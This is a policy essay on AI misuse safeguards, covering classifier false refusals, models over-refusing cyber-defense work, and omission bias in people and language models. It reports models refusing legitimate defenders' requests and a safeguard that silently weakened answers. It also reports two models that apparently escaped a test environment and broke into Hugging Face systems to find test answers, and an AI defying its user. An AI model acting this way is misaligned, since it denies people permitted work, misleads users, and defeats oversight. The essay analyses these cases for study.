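The early classifiers had modest drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which introduced their successor, reports that the earlier system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing. According to Anthropic, the newer system is harder to get around, refuses much less often and adds only about 1% to computing. It saves computing by screening all traffic with a lightweight check of the model's internal activity, then passing only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. At least in Anthropic's own tests, better detection reduced both false refusals and computing without letting more attacks through.

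With Fable 5, Anthropic chose to accept more false refusals. It reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That isn't a false refusal rate, since it includes sessions in which the classifier was right, and a session can contain many requests. The blocks were also spread unevenly across users, so a biologist would have seen them constantly while a programmer might never have seen one.

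Blocked users still got an answer, at launch from Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results on a test called Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The five-point gap is only a rough indication of how much worse the results are for diverted users, because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

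The article's main complaint is that the safeguards prevent outsiders from measuring what Fable 5 can do. Outsiders are partly testing Opus 4.8 when the classifiers are on, and would be testing a model the public can't use if the classifiers were off. People who want more scrutiny of dangerous capabilities have reason to count this as a drawback of the safeguards too.

Biology fallbacks fell by 85% after the August update. Unless the new classifier misses many dangerous requests, this suggests that roughly 85% of what the original filter blocked was material that Anthropic is now willing to allow. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no detection rate for either version. We therefore know much more about how the change helped users than about whether it helped attackers.

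Complaints seem to have contributed to the changes. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its new model, Fable 5.1, that the safeguards had fewer false positives than Fable 5's at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model. Paying customers can push a company to reduce false refusals, but people who might be harmed by misuse usually don't know that a safeguard protects them, so they can't push back in the same way.

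Customers also can't complain about a safeguard they don't know about. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard against helping to develop the most advanced AI models. It made Fable 5 less effective without telling the user, rather than switching to Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. That is less than a tenth as frequent as the early classifiers' refusals. But users may rely on a deliberately weakened answer, when a refusal would have let them go elsewhere.

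Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, after an outcry over a passage in its technical documentation. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. It promised to make the intervention visible and to give developers who use the model through their own software a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed this but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction entirely.

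### Removing knowledge from the model

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test. The developer removes material about cyberattacks from its new model's training data, and the new model scores 80% instead of the 90% it would have scored without the removal.

Whether this counts as a success depends on the comparison. The safeguard lowered hacking skill by 10 percentage points relative to the same model trained on everything, but the new model is still 50 points better at hacking than the previous one. The first comparison is the right one for judging the safeguard if the developer would otherwise have released the model with the material left in. The second is more useful for judging how worried to be about the release. Neither shows how much less useful the safeguard made the model to defenders, who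 need to understand attacks to stop them.

### Refusing to help defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell and colleagues, provides the most detailed measurements of that problem. It covers 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students defend against professional hackers. All the requests were legitimate, so any refusal was a false refusal.

| Requests | Share refused |
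|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| User mentioned being authorized | 21.8% |
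| User did not mention it | 11.6% |

Surprisingly, students who said they had permission were refused more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often pretend to have permission. When the team removed the mention of permission from refused requests, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But a model's answers vary between attempts, so some of those requests might have been answered on a second try with the same wording.

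Some of the results are based on few requests. The models refused 50% of requests that contained both an attack-related word and a mention of authorization, the highest rate in the study. The published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests, or roughly five refusals. The overall comparison between students who mentioned authorization and those who didn't is more reliable, because the smaller group had about 130 requests.

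A bigger problem is how the researchers counted refusals. A program searched each answer for typical phrases, such as "I'm unable to", and counted any answer containing one as a refusal. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", so a helpful answer that told a student a file was potentially malicious would have counted as a refusal. This could have inflated refusal rates most for tasks like malware analysis, where a good answer is likely to discuss danger.

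Campbell and colleagues checked the program against human judgment on 200 answers. The program classified 50% of them as refusals, while the human reviewers classified 35% as refusals. If the program overcounted by the same proportion in the full data, the true overall rate would be about 8.5% instead of 12.2%. That correction is uncertain because the 200 answers were supposed to be a random sample, which should have contained about 12% refusals by the program's count, not 50%. Campbell and colleagues treat their rates as upper limits and think that the patterns still hold, which seems plausible for the larger differences.

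The researchers also tried to find out what set off the refusals by training programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A program that used only attack-related words and mentions of authorization scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. So the models seem to refuse requests whose overall meaning resembles that of a harmful one, rather than working from a simple list of forbidden words. But this finding has the same weakness as the others, because the program might partly be predicting which questions lead to answers about danger.

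Campbell and colleagues describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result. The comparison might have provided outcome evidence by showing whether refusals made teams worse at defending their systems. Even a clear correlation would have needed careful interpretation, because a struggling team might ask for more help with the kinds of task that models refuse.

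The models in the study are several generations old, so its percentages are a poor guide to refusal rates in 2026. But some of what it describes is now deliberate policy. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block includes hacking a system to test its security, which the company acknowledges is part of cybersecurity professionals' daily work. It expects to keep blocking such work until it has better ways to ensure that only trustworthy people have access. It already lifts some of the safeguards for a small group of defenders. Vetting defenders makes more sense than trusting a sentence in a prompt, which an attacker can type as easily as a student, but it helps only those who pass.

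### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, a real attack showed that current safeguards could still hinder defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had used a malicious dataset to break into some of its systems. The agent stole credentials and spread across several groups of computers over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets.

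Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what had happened. Its staff first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. It helped them finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data from leaving the company.

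Log analysis was the only task in the table above that the models never refused. But the students who asked for help with logs presumably weren't submitting thousands of lines of live attack code, as Hugging Face was. A filter could therefore produce no false refusals when its developer tests it on ordinary questions about logs, and still wrongly refuse a company's request in an emergency.

The case shows that a safeguard can block a legitimate defender who is responding to a real break-in. By Anthropic's published standards, such a block would be a mistake, because the company lists log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses its classifiers aren't meant to stop. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, so we can't tell whether Anthropic was one of them.

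How much harm the safeguards did is less clear. Hugging Face didn't report how long it took to switch models or whether the delay made the damage worse. It could switch because it had the staff and computers to run a large model itself. A hospital or a small business might have had no alternative. The case also doesn't show how many attackers the same safeguards had turned away. One incident can prove that a kind of harm happens, but not how common it is or whether the safeguards' benefits outweigh it.

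Some commentators drew stronger conclusions. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. His argument holds only if every blocked user turns to a Chinese model, and some attackers lack the skill or equipment to run an open-weight one. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that it is dangerous to depend on hosted models from the leading American companies during an attack. His business is built around open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face was more cautious. It recommended that defenders have a model of their own ready before an attack, and added that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

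When Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion, it didn't know which model was responsible. The following week, OpenAI announced that the intruders were two of its own models, as Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. They had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to their tests. No criminal had chosen an unrestricted model to avoid the safeguards on hosted ones. The case is therefore poor evidence that safeguards fail to stop human attackers, though it is still good evidence of a problem for defenders.

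### Could safeguards make models misbehave?

A more speculative worry is that safeguards against misuse could make the models themselves less safe. The blogger simeon_c (2026) proposed this in November 2026 in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, after an AI system defied the blogger's cofounder. simeon_c argues that it is hard to make a model resist skilled and persistent people who want its help with something forbidden, and thinks that training it to do so makes it "paranoid" about anything near the forbidden subject. The model may then become misaligned, pursuing aims its developers or users don't want, such as working against its own user or trying to gain power.

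simeon_c suspects that external filters could have a similar effect, since a filter that fires may end the model's task, but holds this view only weakly. The post recommends removing most safeguards against cyberattacks while helping defenders adopt AI faster. For biological weapons, it would keep the external classifiers and remove the safeguards trained into the model.

This is an untested conjecture based largely on one incident. If true, it would increase *N*, the term in the net benefit formula for harm from new risks that a safeguard creates. simeon_c proposes three studies to test it. In the first, researchers would give a model tasks ranging from close to cybersecurity to unrelated, and measure how often it misbehaves. simeon_c predicts that misbehavior will rise steeply near cybersecurity. Even if it does, the cause might be the subject and not the safeguards. Hacking tasks involve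 getting around restrictions, and a model might be more likely to break rules there however its developer had trained it.

In the second study, OpenAI and Anthropic would check what share of recent serious cyber incidents involved their models, and double it to estimate the share involving all closed models. If the estimate exceeded 50%, simeon_c would consider the case for removing the built-in cyber safeguards obvious. But that share leaves out the attacks that the safeguards prevented. Suppose the safeguards stopped 900 attacks and missed 100, while attackers with open models carried out 50. Closed models would then account for two-thirds of the incidents, even though the safeguards had stopped 90% of the attempts to misuse them.

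The third study is the most promising. Researchers would compare models with strong and weak built-in safeguards, combine each with filtering that ranges from none to very strict, and measure misbehavior in every combination. If the tasks and the underlying model stayed the same, they could attribute a difference in misbehavior to the safeguards. Developers would have to run the study themselves or give outsiders access to models with reduced safeguards, which they offer to few people.

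## Harm from acting and harm from failing to act

Developers and lawmakers often have to rely on judgment to decide about safeguards because there is so little evidence about outcomes. Many people judge it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow equal harm by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Someone with this bias will want more proof before acting than before holding back, even if a mistake would do equal harm either way. With AI safeguards, though, people can disagree about which choice counts as acting.

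### The founding experiments

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine deciding whether to vaccinate a child. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe one version, in which the child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. If only the child's survival matters, any rate below 10 in 10,000 is acceptable. Most participants answered well below 9 in 10,000. Their answers averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk.

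The reluctance fell sharply when the researchers said the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. It grew when they said some children were in a "risk group" for death, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could identify those children.

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked students to compare the morality of harmful acts and harmful omissions. In one story, John is about to play tennis against Ivan, a much better player who is allergic to cayenne pepper. At dinner the night before, John either recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne or says nothing when Ivan orders it himself. Ivan falls ill either way. Of 57 students, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. Most of those who made the distinction and gave a clear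 reason said that John did more to cause the illness when he spoke.

John might seem to have weaker intentions when he stays silent, so a second experiment sought to make his intentions the same in both endings. In the silent ending, John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it. Of the 33 students who agreed that John's intentions were the same, 10 (about 30%) still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. That share is much smaller than the earlier 65%, but Spranca and colleagues had changed several details of the story, so the drop can't be attributed to intention alone.

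A third experiment asked 48 people to rate decisions about an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage. In 13% of comparisons, participants rated doing nothing above treatment, even though treatment was safer. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, making treatment the riskier option, participants rated it above doing nothing in only 2% of comparisons. Participants were therefore biased toward doing nothing, but the bias was usually too weak to change which option they preferred.

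### How well the findings have held up

The early experiments were small and used hypothetical cases, but later researchers have reproduced the basic result. In *Omission bias*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated one of the 1991 experiments with 313 people. They showed some participants only the harmful act and others only the harmful omission, so nobody could compare the two. Participants still rated the act as more immoral.

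In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 21 samples from 13 articles to measure how much worse people consider harmful acts than equally harmful omissions. The average effect was a moderate 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some of their checks suggested that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, so the true effect may be smaller. The effect was also weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame, so people may blame a developer for a harmful act more readily than they would avoid the same act themselves.

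The best-known application of omission bias, to vaccination, is also disputed. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. According to Baron and Ritov, mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. But a mother's existing distrust of vaccines might have shaped her answers to the hypothetical questions. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether reluctance to vaccinate reflects a general preference for inaction, and whether it is a bias.

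### Omission bias, status quo bias and loss aversion

Two other tendencies can look like omission bias. Status quo bias is a preference for the way things are now. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. All three usually favor leaving things alone, because keeping the status quo usually requires no action.

Suppose a scheduled update will remove a chatbot's filter at midnight unless an engineer cancels it, so that doing nothing changes the status quo. An engineer with omission bias will lean toward letting the update run, and one with status quo bias will lean toward canceling it. A loss-averse engineer may also cancel it, because the lost protection seems to matter more than the answers users would gain.

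Ritov and Baron used the same idea in a 1992 experiment. When keeping the status quo required action, participants tended to give it up. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo. This suggested that status quo bias was largely omission bias, but Baron and Ritov later found a separate preference for the status quo as well. Loss aversion could explain part of the vaccine result, if people count deaths from the vaccine as a loss and the flu deaths it prevents as a gain. It can't easily explain why some participants wouldn't accept any risk from the vaccine, unless they gave the prevented deaths no weight.

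### Is the asymmetry a mistake?

Harmful acts are often worse than harmful omissions because, as Spranca and colleagues point out, a person who does harm usually meant to and made an effort, while a person who fails to help may not have known that help was needed. Philosophers disagree about whether acts are still worse when knowledge, intention and outcome are the same.

In *Killing and Letting Die* (1985), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver rushing to save five people. The driver may pass by one other person who needs rescuing, even if that person then dies. But if one person is trapped on the road, the driver may not run them over to reach the five. In both cases, driving on would save five people and one would die. A common explanation is that our right not to be killed is stronger than our right to be rescued. The distinction also limits what we can be morally required to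 do. If letting someone die were as bad as killing, spending money on a vacation instead of famine relief would be something like murder.

Consequentialists, who judge choices by their results, deny that the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it matters in itself. James Rachels also rejected the distinction in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), using a pair of cases. One man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another goes to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) explains that this isn't conclusive, because a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and still matter in another.

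Spranca and colleagues agree with consequentialists and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that nobody has defined the difference between acts and omissions in a way that matters morally. If the difference is that John has only a few ways to make Ivan eat the dressing and many ways to not stop him, it's hard to see why the number of ways should affect how wrong his conduct is. They add that philosophers who defend the distinction ultimately rely on intuitions, which may be products of the same bias. But the belief that only results matter also rests on intuitions. The experiments show that many people make the distinction, but they don't show whether people should.

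The distinction is hardest to defend when the same person bears both risks, as in the vaccine case. Other measures harm different people from those they protect. Baron and Ritov mention an old argument against seeding hurricanes (dropping chemicals into them to weaken them). The argument was that even if seeding reduced the total harm, it would hurt different people, and the government would be responsible for harming them. AI filters often raise the same problem, since the toxicologist whose question a filter blocks is probably not the person it saves from an attack. Someone who thinks harming one person to protect another needs a special justification can therefore object to a filter with a net benefit without making an error in reasoning.

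People also have a self-interested reason to prefer omissions. *The omission strategy* proposes that people choose omissions to avoid blame, because others condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions. A company that follows this strategy may serve its own interests, but it isn't choosing the safeguard that is best for the public.

### Why an official may have a different duty

A stranger on a beach who doesn't try to save a drowning swimmer may be blameless, but a lifeguard who does nothing has failed at the job. Officials are more like the lifeguard because they have accepted a duty to protect people. Sunstein and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule went further in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), arguing that the distinction between acts and omissions makes little sense for governments, which are always choosing between possible policies. On this view, a legislature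 that considers and rejects a rule on chatbots is as responsible for the results as one that passes it.

One objection is that governments can fine and imprison people, which is a good reason to judge their actions more strictly than their failures to act. Many people also seem to apply the ordinary distinction between acting and failing to act when they judge officials. Spranca and colleagues had participants judge the brain-damage case as a patient, as a doctor and as a public health official deciding for many patients. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated inaction higher than treatment by an average of 14 points as the patient, 11 as the doctor and 23 as the official. The differences between the roles could be due to chance, but participants showed no sign of holding the official to a more consequentialist standard.

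AI developers have no general duty to rescue people, but their products create some of the risk. A landowner who digs a pit beside a public path can't call the missing fence a mere omission, because digging the pit and leaving it open are parts of the same conduct. For the same reason, it is misleading to say that a developer who releases a dangerous model without a filter has only failed to act.

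### One refused question, several decision-makers

Suppose a man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a toxic level. The chatbot says it can't discuss medication and he should ask a doctor. He takes the ibuprofen for a week and ends up in the hospital.

The chatbot's refusal is an omission, because it withheld a warning it could have given. But if the developer deliberately trained it to refuse medical questions, the developer acted. If the refusals were an accidental result of other training, and the developer noticed but didn't fix them, the developer's failure to fix them was an omission. If a law forbade chatbots to give medical advice, the legislature acted too. The harm to the man is the same in all of these cases, whether it came from an act or an omission.

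| Who decides | Harm from acting | Harm from not acting |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | Gives the man a wrong answer | Refuses a question it could have answered correctly |
| The developer | Trains the chatbot to refuse, or releases one that gives wrong answers | Leaves needless refusals in place, or holds back a useful chatbot |
| The legislature | Bans medical advice that would have helped | Allows medical advice that does harm |

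Omission bias can therefore make AI policy either too cautious or too lax. Suppose 100,000 people ask questions like this one. If the chatbot refuses them all, 20 people come to harm for lack of advice. If it answers them all, 15 come to harm because of its mistakes, so answering is better. But suppose the chatbot currently refuses, and the engineer who could change that is as reluctant to act as the average reluctant participant in the vaccine experiment. The engineer will allow answers only if they harm no more than 10 people, half as many as refusals do. The chatbot therefore keeps refusing, and five more people come to harm than if it answered.

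The bias that led to too many refusals in the previous case can also lead to too few. If the figures are reversed, so that answers harm 20 people and refusals harm 15, a ban on medical answers would be better. But a legislator with the same bias sees the ban as the act, and will support it only if it harms no more than 10 people. The chatbot therefore keeps answering, and again five more people are harmed than necessary.

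### Which victims people notice

People also respond more strongly to victims they can identify. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that many people will donate when a young girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, but hardly anyone is moved when hospitals decline for lack of a sales tax and a few more patients die as a result.

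Harm from a missing AI safeguard is often easier to see than harm caused by a safeguard. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a drug, the transcript records the error and the family can sue the company. If it refuses to answer, the transcript shows only a polite refusal. Suppose a man with a bad back asks about ibuprofen, gets a refusal, and is then harmed by the drug. He may never learn that the chatbot could have warned him, and his doctors would probably blame the ibuprofen. A developer or official who responds mainly to visible harm will add too many safeguards, and critics often say drug regulators do the same.

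But sometimes the harm a safeguard causes is more visible than the harm it prevents. The children killed by passenger-side airbags could be identified, while some of the people the same airbags saved probably never knew they would otherwise have died. Baron and Ritov note that American law held drug companies liable for injuries from compulsory vaccines, even well-made ones, but not for the harm caused by failing to produce a vaccine. Hugging Face could publicly describe how filters had blocked its investigation of a break-in, but no company can describe a break-in that never happened because a filter turned the attacker away.

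Harm from a missing safeguard can also be hard to see. Someone who loses money to a scam email may not know that an AI system wrote it, let alone that a filter could have stopped it. Whether a harm gets noticed depends less on whether it came from acting or failing to act than on whether there is a record of it, an obvious cause and somebody with a reason to complain. Complaints and news stories are therefore a poor guide to which kind of harm is more common.

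### The reversal test

Someone may oppose any change to a safeguard because the current version is the best available, or only because they're used to it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a way to tell the difference. They were writing about whether to enhance human intelligence, but their method works for anything that can be increased or decreased.

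Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies when someone claims that a change in one direction, such as loosening a filter, would make things worse. We then ask them about a change in the opposite direction. If they think tightening the filter would also make things worse, they are in effect claiming that its current strictness is better than any nearby setting. Few settings are that well chosen by luck, so they should explain why this one is. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord say, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

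The invented filter from earlier blocked 95 of 100 attacks and 1% of about a million legitimate requests, with 60% displacement and a cost of $20 per false refusal. A looser setting that blocked 90% of attacks and 0.5% of legitimate requests would allow two more misuses but save about $100,000 in false refusals, so it would be worse than the original only if the average misuse did more than $50,000 of harm. A stricter setting that blocked 98% of attacks and 3% of legitimate requests would prevent 1.2 more misuses but add about $400,000 in false refusals, so it would be worse than the original only if the average misuse did less than about $333,000 of harm.

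Given these figures, anyone who opposes both changes must believe that the average misuse does between $50,000 and $333,000 of harm. They may have good evidence for that. But if they've never thought about how much harm a misuse does, they are probably just attached to the current setting.

Bostrom and Ord recognized that there can be good reasons to oppose changing a quantity in either direction. The change itself can take work, since a developer would have to test a new setting and users would have to learn what the chatbot will now answer. Change can also be risky if nobody knows what it will do, especially if the result might be irreversible. And sometimes a process has already pushed the quantity toward its best value, as evolution may have done with some human traits. A developer could similarly defend its current setting if it had tried twenty and kept the one with the best results,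 but not if it had kept its launch setting because nobody complained.

Developers can replace a filter's classifier as well as adjust its strictness. Someone could therefore pass the reversal test by showing that the current strictness is the best setting for the existing classifier, and still be wrong to oppose replacing that classifier with a more accurate one.

The drawbacks of a change are hard to separate from mere attachment to the status quo, so Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test. Suppose a software fault gradually makes the filter more lenient, and the developer tightens it to compensate. Later an engineer fixes the fault, which leaves the filter stricter than it was originally. If the developer would rather not loosen it again, that is a reason to think the stricter setting would have been better all along. The inference isn't certain, because the developer may only want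 to avoid the trouble of another change.

Both tests are useful because they make people who defend the current setting give reasons, as people who want to change it normally have to. Neither test can show which direction is better.

### Do language models have the same bias?

People increasingly ask chatbots for moral advice. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 people in the United States, and found that the models recommended inaction in moral dilemmas more often than the participants did.

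The researchers also asked people and models to choose between self-interest and helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

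In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models were also biased toward answering "no". They asked about the same choice in opposite ways, such as whether to stay and whether to leave. In the study based on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points when the wording changed, while the models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

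The biases probably come from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases. The version without fine-tuning and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. So developers may have made their models more biased while trying to make them behave well. Maier told Dolan that the team hadn't tested whether the biased advice changes what people do.

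Other results are less consistent. In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), 14 models given no special instructions answered "yes" to ethical dilemmas 66% of the time on average. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models could change their answers when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A preference measured with only one wording may therefore partly reflect that wording.

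*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by asking about every dilemma in two ways. In one, a friend will painlessly kill a badly injured, suffering deer if you say so. In the other, the friend will kill it unless you stop them. A model that consistently favors ending the deer's suffering should say "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Saying "no" to both favors inaction regardless of the result, which the researchers count as omission bias, while saying "yes" to both is action bias.

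They tested 13 models on 218 such pairs. These are the results for nine of them:

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
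| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

In all three model families where Lee and colleagues compared a larger model with a smaller one, the larger had less omission bias. But some models with little omission bias, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 4.3, were more inclined to act whatever the result. None of the 13 models tested was among the strongest of late 2026, so current chatbots may do better or worse.

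The percentages would be lower for a typical dilemma. Lee and colleagues kept only the dilemmas on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers. For the eight models in the main test, omission bias averaged about 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas. The researchers also made the models answer "yes" or "no", so the results don't show how often a chatbot would refuse a real request.

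Lee and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in those eight models. Telling them to think step by step cut average omission bias from 30% to 14% but raised action bias from 6% to 14%. Another instruction, similar to the reversal test, had each model give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, and then give a final answer. With this instruction, omission bias rose to 57%. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model already leaning toward inaction may use the extra reasoning to justify its first answer.

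## Who should have to prove what

People tend to want more proof before acting than before holding back, but that tendency doesn't tell us who ought to supply the proof. One proposal is to treat safety interventions and AI systems alike. The argument for an equal burden has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever imposes a measure on many people should show that it does more good than harm.
2. Developers and governments impose AI safety interventions on many people.
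3. These interventions can do harm.
4. So developers and governments should show that their AI safety interventions have a net benefit.

The burden of proof is the same for AI systems as for safety interventions because the same reasoning applies to both. A company that releases a powerful model affects many people, including some who never chose to use it, and the model can do harm. Anyone who wants proof for models but not for filters, or the reverse, has to identify a relevant difference.

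The third premise is the easiest to defend, since safeguards have already hindered students practicing cyber defense and a company investigating a break-in. But almost anything can do some harm. Even a one-line warning might annoy people into ignoring a more important one. If that possibility were enough to require a full study, developers could hardly change anything, so the amount of proof has to depend on how much harm is at stake.

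The second premise fits some interventions better than others. If a chatbot's filter is overcautious, its users can often switch to another chatbot, as Hugging Face did when it ran an open-weight model itself. When a law covers every chatbot, they have no alternative to switch to. The case for a burden of proof is therefore stronger for mandates than for one company's safeguards.

The first premise has a political defense. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government must be able to explain its restrictions, especially when they burden some people much more than others. This is a reason to demand proof from governments. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if companies rely on forecasts that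 the two would keep out of public policy.

Even for governments, the premise needs an exception for emergencies, so that they can sometimes act first and supply the evidence later. A firefighter who orders everyone out of a building doesn't first have to show that leaving will do more good than harm. We accept this because delay could be deadly and people can soon go back inside.

### Should whoever creates the risk carry the burden?

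A common objection is that developers should have to do all the proving because they create the risk. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators choose categories of risk and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. Developers would have to show that they stay below these limits. Its example limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, internal workings or training, and from the company's security and emergency planning. Nuclear reactor designers already have to show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years.

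Developers would struggle to meet such a burden. A statistician would need about 300,000 similar releases without an attack to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that a release has less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of leading to one. In behavioral tests, a model with a hidden aim may give the same answers as a model without one. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) examines seven laws and policy documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. It argues that governments increasingly want evidence of properties, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that present testing can't establish. It considers behavioral tests often good enough for narrower claims, such as limited demographic bias. If a regulator required proof of the harder properties for every model, the requirement would amount to a ban.

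Even if developers could meet the burden, their safeguards might still need justification. A factory can't insist that its neighbors prove the net benefit of a filter on its chimney, because the factory makes the smoke and pays for the filter. But much of the harm from an AI filter falls on users, such as toxicologists, who didn't create the risk. *Affirmative safety* recommends considering the costs and benefits of remedies when setting priorities, but its thresholds are based only on risk, so a developer could meet them with a needlessly strict filter.

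*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, found that the reports treated AI as unavoidable and mostly left out the option of slowing or refusing its adoption. It describes an alternative that would broaden the burden of proof by asking those who promote AI what evidence of benefit justifies its spread. People who accept that test for AI systems have little reason to reject it for safety filters.

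### The precautionary principle

The idea that risk creators should carry the burden of proof has a long history in environmental policy, where it is part of the precautionary principle. The principle has weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992, contains a weak form, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists, calls for precautions even when cause and effect aren't fully established, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the risky activity.

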